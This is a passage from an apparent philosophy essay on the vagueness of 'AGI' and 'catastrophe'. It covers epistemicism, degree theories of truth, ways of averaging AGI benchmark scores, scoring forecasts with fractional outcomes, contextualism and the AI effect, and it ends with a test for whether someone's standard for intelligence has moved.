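Williamson's reply, however, does not depend on how much a word is used. If his rule for ties can turn patchy use into an exact cutoff for "bald", it can do the same for "AGI". If it can't, more use of "bald" would not give that word an exact cutoff.

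Sparse use is more likely to affect how easily the cutoff moves. A remark by one prominent executive could change how people use "AGI" far more than any single remark could change how they use "bald". In the worked example, slight differences in use might then put the cutoff anywhere from 45 to 90, instead of from 65 to 75. Epistemicists should therefore expect "AGI" to have an unusually wide borderline zone, as it seems to.

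The conflict over the word "AGI" is more damaging because it casts doubt on whether there is a single cutoff. Kerr and Scharp note that Williamson applies his account to one person's use of a word as well as to a whole community's. If Greg Brockman's use of "AGI" fixes one cutoff and Gary Marcus's fixes another, both men could be right about Astra, each in his own sense. No single release would then be the first AGI in everyone's sense.

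MacFarlane also argues that one person's cutoff can change from one conversation to the next. He imagines eleven apples, ranging from 52 to 92 millimetres across. A speaker can ask for "the large apple", treating only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples", treating several as large, and the meaning of "large" allows both. Any cutoff must depend partly on what the speaker intends. But speakers rarely have an exact figure in mind, and their listeners couldn't recognise it if they did. MacFarlane concludes that a cutoff nobody knows cannot help explain how people understand one another. This is a strong argument against a hidden cutoff for "AGI", a term people often use without any figure in mind.

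Williamson's reply that messy use can fix an exact cutoff is therefore as good for "AGI" as for "bald", but it is a much weaker defence of the claim that the cutoff is the same for everybody.

The cutoff for "AGI" may be easier to discover than the cutoff for "bald". No natural boundary separates bald people from everyone else, but general intelligence might depend on a mechanism that a system either has or lacks. That mechanism could then define the boundary of "AGI", as atomic number does for "gold", and researchers could find the cutoff by discovering the mechanism.

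### Whether data could reveal the cutoff

Kerr and Scharp think that technology may reveal hidden cutoffs even without such a mechanism. Companies now record vast amounts of what people say and do, and machine learning can find patterns in those records. Their proposal, technological epistemicism, holds that vagueness is ignorance of sharp boundaries, but that better data and methods can reduce the ignorance. They present it as a possibility, and suspect that some vagueness is of other kinds. Williamson left open whether a being with much greater cognitive powers could know the truth about a borderline case.

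Kerr and Scharp find four grounds for ignorance of the cutoff in Williamson's book. Nobody knows the whole pattern of a word's use, the pattern could easily have been different, nobody knows how it fixes a meaning, and it contains mistakes. They answer the first with large-scale data collection and the others with linguistics. Linguists mostly test theories of meaning against a narrow range of evidence, such as speakers' judgments about which sentences follow from others or contradict them. For example, "he buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight" implies "he buttered the bread in the kitchen". People who mistake some windows for doors still make the same judgments of this kind, so Kerr and Scharp conclude that meanings are much more stable than Williamson supposes.

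They imagine an app called the Ultimate Dictionary. Someone points a phone at a wall and asks whether the wall is mauve, and the app replies that it is lavender. People might not believe the answer without a reason, so the app has an "Explain Answer" button. The button could use SHAP, an existing method that estimates how much each input contributed to a program's answer.

The app can find the cutoff of "AGI" only if an exact cutoff exists, the data distinguish it from nearby alternatives, and people can tell that the app has found the right one. The judgments that linguists study don't seem fine enough to distinguish between nearby cutoffs. For example, "If a system at 70 is an AGI, so is a system at 80" is true wherever the cutoff is. Kerr and Scharp anticipate a similar objection and reply that linguists' theories do assign each word an exact set of things. But a theory can assign a word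 an exact set even if no evidence favours that set over a slightly different one.

They also count patterns of classification as relevant evidence. These patterns bear directly on the cutoff, but classifications of borderline cases vary easily, which is why Williamson thought the cutoff could easily have been elsewhere. The more stable evidence is too coarse to locate the cutoff.

Checking the app's answer would be just as hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how anyone could recognise the correct rule for deriving a word's meaning from its use, except by checking whether the rule gave the correct boundaries. SHAP might show that poor autonomy counted heavily against Astra, but it wouldn't show whether autonomy should have counted that heavily.

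Kerr and Scharp's most practical example is plant classification. Some programs trained on botanists' labelled examples classify plants better than many experts do. Kerr and Scharp describe a plant that experts can't classify, even when they know its genetics and biochemistry, until a program identifies it as an orchid. In their view, this makes "orchid" less vague. But orchids are a natural group, and Kerr and Scharp say that an orchid is still an orchid if an expert denies it. Nobody has shown that AGIs form such a group. A program that learned "AGI" from people's statements would get contradictory labels for the same systems. Two such programs could agree about every clear case and still put the cutoff at 66 and 74, with no evidence to show which was right.

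The data could still show which systems almost everyone calls AGIs, which almost nobody does, and how engineers' judgments differ from investors'. If people then agreed to accept the app's verdicts, "AGI" would have an exact cutoff, but their agreement would have created it.

### Setting a threshold without claiming to find one

When someone has to set a threshold, an epistemicist can advise them to introduce a new term. A regulator could say that a "Class A system" is one that scores at least 70 on a named test. She doesn't need to know where AGI begins, because the new term means whatever she says it means. If she announced instead that AGI begins at 70, she would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. Even if the hidden cutoff were 70, she would be right only by luck, since a critic who preferred 68 would have just as much reason for his figure.

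She should also say openly that the term is new. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who quietly gives an old word an exact meaning has changed the subject, and listeners may think she has discovered something about the original subject. If she admits the change, she can defend the exact line by its purpose, such as catching dangerous systems early or sparing harmless ones from costly rules, instead of having to defend it as the correct boundary of the old word.

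If she wants to say that every Class A system is an AGI, she should set the threshold well above the disputed range, at 80 or more in the worked example. Some AGIs will score below that, so she must not treat a lower score as proof that a system isn't an AGI.

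## Measuring how far a threshold has been reached

A regulator who defines a "Class A system" gets a yes or no for every model, but not a measure of how close each model came. Degree theories keep that information by letting "this system is an AGI" be true to any degree from 0 to 1. People already talk about progress this way. In April 2026 Greg Brockman said "I'm basically 70 to 80% there", which Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, interpreted as Brockman's estimate of how close AGI was. It is hard to say what such a percentage measures.

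### Calculating with degrees

On the earlier straight line from 0 at a Remote Labor Index score of 30% to 1 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 is an AGI to degree 0.23, and the imaginary rival at 60% is one to degree 0.6. A degree theorist also needs rules for longer sentences. These are the usual ones:

- "Not A" has a degree of 1 minus the degree of A.
- "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two (the min rule).
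- "A or B" is as true as the truer of the two (the max rule).
- "If A then B" is wholly true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise its degree is 1 minus the amount by which B falls short of A. This rule comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz.

All four agree with ordinary logic when every statement is wholly true or wholly false.

Łukasiewicz's rule measures the small shortfalls from truth that add up in the sorites argument. "If a system at 60% is an AGI, so is one at 59%" leads from a statement true to degree 0.60 to one true to degree 0.58, so the conditional is true to degree 0.98. Accepting it as wholly true is only a small error. But the argument needs fifty such steps to get from 80%, where "this is an AGI" is wholly true, to 30%, where it is wholly false, and fifty shortfalls of 0.02 add up to 1. Smaller steps give the same total, because with steps of a tenth of a point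 each conditional is true to degree 0.998, but the argument needs 500 of them.

If A has degree a and "if A then B" has degree c, then B has a degree of at least a + c − 1. It is therefore safe to reason from a few nearly true premises but not from hundreds, because the shortfalls add up. The rules also explain why tolerance is so tempting. A general claim is as true as its least true instance, because "every" works like a long "and", so "losing one point never stops a system being an AGI" is true to degree 0.98. This explanation would fail if "if A then B" just meant "not A, or B". The max rule would then make the step from 55% to 54% only half true, although people find it no less convincing than the others.

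### Fine's counterexample with numbers

Kit Fine objects that theories of this kind treat two very different sentences alike, and the problem looks worse with figures. "Fable 5.2 is an AGI and the rival is an AGI" joins statements true to degrees 0.23 and 0.6, so the min rule gives it 0.23, which seems reasonable. "Fable 5.2 is an AGI and the rival is not" joins statements true to degrees 0.23 and 0.4, so it also gets 0.23, but it shouldn't be even slightly true, because the rival is the better system. The result is absurd for systems near the middle of the range, where the min rule makes "the system at 54% is an AGI and the system at 56% is not" true to degree 0.48.

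Another rule that uses only the two degrees won't fix this. Łukasiewicz's logic has a stricter kind of "and", which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. It correctly gives 0 to "Fable 5.2 is an AGI and the rival is not", but it also gives 0 to "Fable 5.2 is an AGI and the rival is an AGI". Every such rule fails for a system at exactly 55%, where "it is an AGI" and "it is not an AGI" are both true to degree 0.5. The rule must give "it is an AGI and it is an AGI" the same degree as "it is an AGI and it is not an AGI", even though the first only repeats a statement and the second is a contradiction.

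The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to the max rule for "or". If a man is on the borderline between average height and tall, nobody can sincerely call him either one, but anyone can sincerely say that he is tall or of average height. The max rule makes that statement only as true as its truer half, so it can't explain why people can assert the whole statement but neither half.

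In "Vagueness by Degrees" (1997), Dorothy Edgington solves this by letting degrees, which she calls verities, combine as probabilities do. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity of B given A, meaning the verity B would have if we decided to count A as true. If we count Fable 5.2 as an AGI, we must count the better rival as one too. So "both are AGIs" has verity 0.23 × 1 = 0.23, and "Fable 5.2 is an AGI and the rival is not" has verity 0.23 × 0 = 0. The verity of "A or B" is the verity of A plus the verity of B, minus the verity of "A and B". For the system at 55%, "it is an AGI or it is not" therefore has verity 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.

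Edgington's method also distinguishes cases that the min rule scores the same. Suppose one system is clearly autonomous and half general, while another is half autonomous and half general. Under the min rule, "it is autonomous and general" is true to degree 0.5 for both. If the two qualities are independent, Edgington's method gives the first system 0.5 and the second 0.25, which better reflects the first system's advantage.

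Verities are not probabilities in the ordinary sense, because a person who knew every fact about the system at 55% would still give "it is an AGI" a verity of 0.5. But they do explain how the sorites argument goes wrong. In a valid argument, the conclusion's shortfall from 1 can't exceed the sum of the premises' shortfalls, so fifty premises with a verity of 0.98 each can lead to a wholly false conclusion. Edgington's difficulty, which supervaluationists share, is that she must accept "some score is the lowest that makes a system an AGI" as wholly true, although for each particular score, the claim that it is the lowest has a verity close to 0.

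Nicholas Smith defends the older rules in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008). He starts from the view that a word is vague when very similar things differ very little in how truly it applies to them. This condition is weaker than tolerance, which allows no difference, and it produces no paradox. It also counts against any theory on which a vague word suddenly stops being true, because the word would then apply much more truly to one of two nearly identical systems than to the other.

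A defender of the min rule can answer Fine by citing the experiments in which many ordinary speakers described borderline cases as "both". Perhaps "it is an AGI and it is not" is half true of the system at 55%. That reply is fair for a single system, but it doesn't help when comparing the systems at 54% and 56%, because nobody is inclined to say that the worse one qualifies and the better one doesn't. Anyone comparing several systems should therefore combine degrees in Edgington's way. The two methods can use the same number for a single statement about a single system.

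### What GPT-5's 57% measures

The psychometric standard is the best-known attempt to measure progress towards AGI numerically. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the standard's ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score and is divided into narrower parts. Culture, for example, is part of general knowledge and counts for 2% of the total.

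| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

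These scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists no others, so GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have no official total. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

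Khoja and Hiscott call GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI". This describes GPT-5's progress towards AGI, not the degree to which "GPT-5 is an AGI" is true. Someone who has walked 57% of the way to Rome isn't in Rome at all, so "she is in Rome" isn't true to degree 0.57. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% signifies AGI, so on a strict reading of their definition, "GPT-5 is an AGI" is simply false.

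To get a degree of truth from the score, we need a curve that starts at 0 for clear non-AGIs and reaches 1 for clear AGIs. A program with full marks in mathematics and none in anything else would score 10% and clearly wouldn't be an AGI, so the curve should still be at 0 there. A score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested. Most educated adults would presumably score less, and they clearly have general intelligence, so the curve should probably reach 1 before 100%. GPT-5 scored 57%, so a straight line rising from 0 at 10% to 1 at 80% makes "GPT-5 is an AGI" true to degree 0.67, while a line from 40% to 90% makes it true to degree 0.34. The degree of truth would equal the score only if the curve happened to be at 0.57 when the score is 57%.

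By contrast, Todd guesses that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to test. If he is right, no curve based on this score should reach 1.

Brockman's "70 to 80%" is even harder to interpret, since it might be the distance covered towards AGI, a degree of truth or his confidence that AGI had arrived. By September, according to the AGI Society, he was saying "I do think we're there". Someone who had taken the figure as a distance would conclude that the models had covered the remaining 20 to 30% in five months. If it was his confidence, he might just have changed his mind.

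### Turning ten abilities into one number

In an average, a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total "could be misleading" for this reason. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much the result depends on the kind of average. He uses the generalised mean. For ability scores s₁ to s₁₀, it is

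Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as p approaches −∞, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati used an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, which had an ordinary average of 58%. The geometric mean of those scores (the limit as p approaches 0) was 16%, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) was 0%. His measure, which averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, gave 24%.

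The figure of 16% depends heavily on the tiny positive number that Fourati substituted for GPT-5's score of zero on memory storage. He replaced the zero because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. He also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its ordinary average is 61%, only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean is about 55%.

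Under degree theory's min rule, an "and" statement is only as true as its least true part. If "AGI" means "good at knowledge and good at mathematics and good at memory", and so on through the list, the rule makes "GPT-5 is an AGI" wholly false, because GPT-5 scores 0% on memory storage. Fourati similarly argues that an AI that fails completely at long-term memory or perception can't be general, whatever its average, although he thinks the lowest score alone is too crude a measure.

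A problem for that argument is that a blind person would score zero on visual processing and can still clearly be generally intelligent. Similarly, after brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form hardly any lasting new memories of events, yet his measured IQ was above average. These cases show that "AGI" doesn't require every ability on a list. They don't show that GPT-5 is an AGI, because it has several weaknesses at once and Molaison could draw on what he had learned before the surgery.

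The choice of weights is as open as the choice of average. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32% instead of 57%. If it didn't count at all, GPT-5 would score 63%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases a measure of generality on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability. On that measure, a system that scored perfectly on reasoning and language but couldn't sense or move anything would get 50%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the theory determines the list of abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, while the weights and the rule for combining scores "remain discretionary at decision-relevant points".

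Many ordinary words raise the same difficulty. Égré (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of "intelligent", which leaves open both which qualities matter and how to combine them. In "Multidimensional Adjectives", the philosophers Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden compare combining such qualities to turning many voters' preferences into one decision, with each quality corresponding to a voter.

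Suppose three systems rank as follows.

| Ability | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A | B | C |
| Memory | B | C | A |
| Vision | C | A | B |

If the system that does better on most abilities is nearer to being an AGI, then A is nearer than B, B is nearer than C, and C is nearer than A, so no ranking can satisfy all three comparisons.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. Applied to AI, his theorem concerns rules that take the ranking of three or more systems on each ability and produce a single overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

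- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- A system that is better on every ability is better overall.
- The comparison between two systems depends only on how those two rank on each ability.
- No single ability always decides the result.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the theorem because they use scores, which contain more information than rankings. But adding scores assumes that a point of mathematics is worth the same as a point of memory. Suppose system X scores 90% on mathematics and 20% on memory, and system Y scores 60% and 45%. X has the higher average, 55% to 52.5%. If the memory test gave more credit for partial recall, the memory scores might rise to 30% for X and 65% for Y. Y would then be ahead, 62.5% to 60%, although neither system had changed and X was still better at mathematics and Y at memory.

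Some comparisons don't depend on any of these choices. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it is nearer to AGI on any weighting that gives those seven some importance.

### Two curves for catastrophe

"Catastrophe" seems easier to grade, because deaths provide a single scale. Suppose that an event that kills 50 people is clearly not a catastrophe and one that kills 10,000 clearly is. Between them, the degree of catastrophe could defensibly rise in a straight line, with each additional death adding the same amount. It could also rise logarithmically, so that going from 100 deaths to 200 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The straight line treats every life equally. The logarithmic curve fits the way people compare disasters, since going from 100 deaths to 200 seems to change what kind of event it was, while going from 5,000 to 5,100 doesn't.

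For N deaths, the straight line gives a degree of (N − 50) / 9,950, and the logarithmic curve gives log(N / 50) / log(200).

| Deaths | Degree on the straight line | Degree on the logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

If a cyberattack on hospitals kills 1,000 people, "this was a catastrophe" is more true than false on one curve and nearly false on the other. Both curves classify the two clear cases the same way and rank events in the same order of severity, so we can't use the clear cases or the ranking to choose between the curves.

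Égré describes another way to get a curve. If the threshold for "tall" varies between uses around an average of 180 centimetres, the chance that a man exceeds it rises along an S-shaped curve as his height increases. Researchers could build a similar curve for "catastrophe" by asking many people where they would put the threshold. The curve would show what share of people would call an event a catastrophe, but a degree theorist would still have to argue that this share is the same as the degree to which it is true that the event is one.

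Anyone who has to act on a graded measure still needs a cutoff. A relief agency might release its emergency fund whenever an event is more a catastrophe than not, meaning to a degree above 0.5. It would then pay out above 5,025 deaths on the straight line and above about 707 on the logarithmic curve. Either way, the agency's rule sets a minimum death toll, but less openly than a law that defines a catastrophe by the number of deaths.

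### Scoring a forecast of a fractional outcome

If outcomes can be partly true, a forecasting question can have a fractional answer. Suppose a forecaster doesn't yet know D, the degree to which an event will turn out to be a catastrophe. Her expected degree, μ, is the average of D's possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her best forecast, f, equals μ under both of the usual scoring rules.

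The Brier score is a penalty of (f − D)². We can write f − D as (f − μ) + (μ − D). When we square this and take the average over her probabilities, the cross term 2(f − μ)(μ − D) vanishes, because the average of D is μ. The expected penalty is therefore

(f − μ)² + the variance of D.

She can't affect the variance, so she does best by making the first part zero, which means choosing f = μ.

The logarithmic score normally gives a penalty of −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. For a fractional outcome we can weight the two penalties by D and 1 − D. The expected penalty is then

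−μ ln f − (1 − μ) ln(1 − f).

The slope of the penalty with respect to f is (f − μ) / (f(1 − f)). This is negative when f is below μ and positive when f is above it, so the penalty is again smallest at f = μ.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of no catastrophe (degree 0), a 30% chance of a borderline one (degree 0.4) and a 20% chance of a clear one (degree 1). Her expected degree of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.32.

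| Forecast | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, the chance of a clear catastrophe | 0.160 | 0.667 |
| 0.32, the expected degree | 0.146 | 0.627 |
| 0.50, the chance of at least a borderline one | 0.178 | 0.693 |

In "Degree of Belief Is Expected Truth Value" (2010), Smith argues that someone's degree of belief in a vague statement should equal the average of the statement's possible degrees of truth, weighted by their probabilities.

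But 0.32 is also the best forecast for someone who is certain that the event will be a catastrophe to degree 0.32, and who therefore sees no danger of a clear catastrophe. An emergency planner needs to know which kind of forecaster she is listening to, so she should ask for the separate probabilities as well. Under the logarithmic score, even a forecaster who is certain of degree 0.32 and right gets a penalty of 0.627. The organiser can correct this by subtracting the lowest penalty possible for the actual value of D, which doesn't change the best forecast.

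Forecasters also need to see the curve in advance. Someone who correctly foresees exactly 1,000 deaths should forecast 0.57 if she expects the organiser to use the logarithmic curve. If the organiser uses the straight line instead, her Brier penalty is 0.22, nearly as bad as the 0.25 she would get for answering 50% to a yes-or-no question.

Fractional outcomes already exist on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on user-written questions, which can resolve to a percentage. One such question, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, was about whether an AI would beat the combined forecasts of users of Metaculus, a forecasting site. If nobody had clearly shown the answer, the question would resolve to its author's credence that an existing AI could do it after four months of one engineer's work. That percentage would reflect the author's uncertainty about a fact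 that an experiment could settle, so it is a probability and not a degree of truth. The proof still applies because it depends only on the number to which the question resolves.

### What the exact number is worth

The obvious objection to degrees of truth is that they are falsely precise. It seems silly to say that "Fable 5.2 is an AGI" is true to degree 0.226 and not 0.227. Degree theorists wanted to avoid one artificially sharp line between true and false, but they seem to have drawn infinitely many. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it".

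The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply. A triangle is a poor model of a circle, but the model improves as the polygon gains sides, even though a circle has no straight sides. Repeating an approach that works badly at first can therefore be useful if the aim is to model something. On this view, the degree 0.226 is a feature of the model, like the polygon's corners, so there is no need to ask whether it is exactly right.

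This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. If the number is a modelling choice, two people who assign 0.226 and 0.3 to the same statement needn't disagree about anything, and neither can correct the other. Smith accepts something close to this. He thinks the way people use a vague word leaves several assignments of degrees equally acceptable, with none uniquely correct. The theory then has much the same structure as supervaluationism, with a range of acceptable curves in place of a range of acceptable cutoffs. Only what holds on every acceptable curve is independent of anyone's choice.

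The polygon comparison also overstates how well we can measure degrees of catastrophe. We can check a polygon against the circle and see the error shrink as we add sides, but we can't check the two catastrophe curves against the true degree to which 1,000 deaths are a catastrophe. Adding decimal places wouldn't bring the curves closer together. If both curves are acceptable, an official reporting on the cyberattack can say that it was a catastrophe to a degree between 0.10 and 0.57, but she would tell people more by reporting that it killed 1,000.

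## Checking whether the standard has moved

A careful measurement of an AI system can still mislead people if the standard has changed since the last one. Contextualists think such changes happen constantly, because they hold that a vague word's boundary shifts with the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the boundary to the horizon, which a traveller never reaches because it moves with her. If "intelligent" and "AGI" work like this, it is hard to tell an honest change of standard from an evasion.

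### Why tolerance is tempting

Nearly every solution to the sorites argument rejects tolerance, but Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, complains that other theories often fail to explain why people believed it. An epistemicist, for example, can explain why nobody knows where the cutoff for "tall" is. But when people consider any two men who differ in height by a millimetre, they also feel sure that the cutoff isn't between those two. Contextualists try to explain this feeling, and some think it is correct every time.

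Hans Kamp developed a supervaluationist theory in 1975 but gave it up because it didn't explain why tolerance is appealing. In his 1981 theory, a context consists of the statements people have already accepted. Take the step "if Monday's system isn't an AGI, neither is Tuesday's". To judge it, we first add "Monday's system isn't an AGI" to the accepted statements. The two systems are nearly identical, so in this new context Tuesday's isn't an AGI either, and the step is true. Every other step is true for the same reason. Kamp still has to reject the general premise that covers them all, so he changes the logic of "every" to let a general claim be false even if all its instances are true. This change is a serious drawback, and Graff would rather avoid it.

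Scott Soames holds that speakers have discretion over borderline cases. As Åkerman explains in *Contextualist theories of vagueness* (2012), an accepted remark goes on a kind of conversational scoreboard. If somebody calls Fred tall and nobody objects, Fred counts as tall, and so does anyone of nearly the same height. Soames thinks people find tolerance plausible because they confuse it with this rule. The rule covers only people close in height to someone explicitly called tall, so it doesn't extend down the line to the shortest man.

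Diana Raffman's *Vagueness without paradox* (1994) gives a psychological explanation. Raffman imagines fifty patches that run from red to orange, each just noticeably different from the next. Two neighbours both look red when a viewer judges them as a pair, though she might classify them differently one at a time. People confuse this truth about pairs with the false claim that neighbours always get the same word. At some patch the viewer has to stop saying "red", and Raffman thinks the viewer's perception then flips, much as a drawing of a duck can suddenly look like a rabbit. The viewer calls the new patch orange, and would now also use "orange" for several patches she called red a moment ago. She never puts two neighbours in different categories at the same time.

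Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, argues that "John is tall" means that John has significantly more height than some norm. What counts as significant, and so where the boundary lies, depends on people's interests. Someone who spills a few grains of coffee from a scoop can treat the remaining amount as the same for present purposes, because replacing the grains isn't worth the trouble. Similarly, when someone compares two men of nearly equal height, distinguishing them isn't worth the trouble, so either both are significantly taller than the norm or neither is. An exact boundary always exists, but it never falls between two such similar cases while someone is comparing them.

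In Graff's example, an art collector keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another, and receives a painted spectrum from red to orange. If she cuts it in two without thinking, she can truthfully say afterwards that the red half hangs in the red room. If she agonises over where to cut, the colours on either side of any cut look too alike to separate.

These explanations may work without contextualism. Åkerman points out that the similarity between two neighbouring cases could lead people to judge them alike without changing whether the judgment is true. An epistemicist could accept everything Raffman reports about viewers and still hold that the cutoff stays fixed and the viewers misjudge where it is. The appeal of tolerance is therefore weak evidence that boundaries move.

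### Shifting judgments in the laboratory

Raffman and two psychologists from Ohio State University tested her prediction about the flip. According to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Out of the blue*, they showed people patches one at a time, running from clear blue to clear green, and asked them to classify each as blue, green or borderline. As soon as someone switched from "blue" to "green", the experimenters showed the previous patch again. People now called it green, although they had called it blue a few seconds earlier. Psychologists call this tendency to stay in a state after entering it hysteresis.

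*Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* reports a different result from another pair of studies, in which people classified squares on the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. As the colours changed, people gave up their first category sooner, an effect the researchers call enhanced contrast. This is the reverse of the hysteresis they were looking for, in which people keep their first category for longer. The two results are compatible, since people might switch early and then be reluctant to switch back. But together they leave it uncertain whether someone who has followed every AI release will be slow to call a new model an AGI, out of habit, or quick to do so, because it is so unlike the models she started with.

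Results for colour words may also be a poor guide to "AGI". Hyde and Raffman acknowledge that words such as "old" and "rich", which don't describe how things look, might give different results. "AGI" is even less like "blue" than those words are, and people usually have weeks between one model and the next in which to argue.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck described it in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good draughts, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. People usually quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but by his own account he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

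Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* updated the complaint in November 2025. Chess lost much of its importance in discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test in 2025 was barely news. A friend of the article's writer suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman.

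People also complain that the standard for AGI has fallen. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* traces the term from Ben Goertzel, who in the early 2000s required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, because it requires AGI to outperform people, not just match them, and to do so at most paid work, which may cover much more than "many fields". In 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues also complained that claims of AGI's arrival redefined the term. Both complaints can be right, because some people may have raised their standard for "intelligent" while others lowered theirs for "AGI".

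Graff's analysis explains how a standard can rise without anyone redefining a word. She may tell a young nephew "you're so tall", even though he is short for his age, if he is much taller than she expected. Similarly, "intelligent", said of a program, may mean significantly more capable than people expect software to be. A program that could draft a serviceable will would have met that standard easily in 1995 but doesn't meet it now. This explanation applies only to words used relative to other software. If "AGI" means a system that matches a well-educated adult, better software is no reason for the standard to move, because adults haven't changed much since 1995.

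### What news about AI does to people's standards

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea at Stanford, as Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. They listed ten attributes they thought humans shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. The respondents rated humans higher on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

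Another group of about 800 people then read an article. Half read about the AI revolution and half read about trees, and all of them rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin got the same result when they merely told people that AI was improving. They ran four such experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in all.

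Santoro and Monin call their finding the "AI effect" too, but it isn't quite what McCorduck and Tesler described. Readers of the AI article did not rate logic or language as less essential to being human, as the researchers had expected them to, but only attached more importance to what machines seemed to lack. The ratings were also about being human, and someone could think humour essential to that but not to intelligence. So the experiments support only half of the usual complaint, the claim that progress in AI leads people to emphasise whatever it can't yet do. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools every day would still react the same way.

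### A test for moved goalposts

Suppose someone proposes a test for intelligence, a machine passes it, and she still won't call the machine intelligent. Her standard may have risen. It may also have stayed the same, and the test turned out to be a poor sign of whether a machine meets it, just as an exam mark is a poor sign of knowledge when the student has already seen the questions. Or she may have changed her wording because it suits her. These steps help tell the explanations apart.

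1. Find out what this particular person said before the machine passed. If an enthusiast proposed the test and a sceptic now rejects it, nobody has moved anything.
2. Ask whether she offered the test as the standard itself or as a sign of some other ability. If passing was supposed to be enough by definition, her refusal shows that her standard has changed.
3. If the test was a sign of some other ability, look for separate evidence of that ability. If the machine lacks it, the test was a poor sign. If the machine has it and she still refuses, her standard has risen.
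4. Apply her present standard to cases she has always accepted. If most adults would fail it, and she has always called most adults intelligent, it is higher than the one she used to apply.
5. Ask whether she gains from the new wording, whether she adopted it when she began to gain, and whether she keeps to it when it costs her something. This step comes last because a person with an interest may still have a good reason.

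Chess is a fairly easy case. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue won without general intelligence. Because Hofstadter had treated winning at chess as a sign of general intelligence, he could refuse to call Deep Blue intelligent without changing his standard. According to Scientific American, he has also argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to keep humans special. Many people may do that, but his guess about chess shows that a sincere person can also choose a bad test.

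The Turing test is a harder case, because people have expected different things of it. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The judges who tested GPT-4.5 were right 27% of the time, so the model did far better than he predicted, but about 25 years later.

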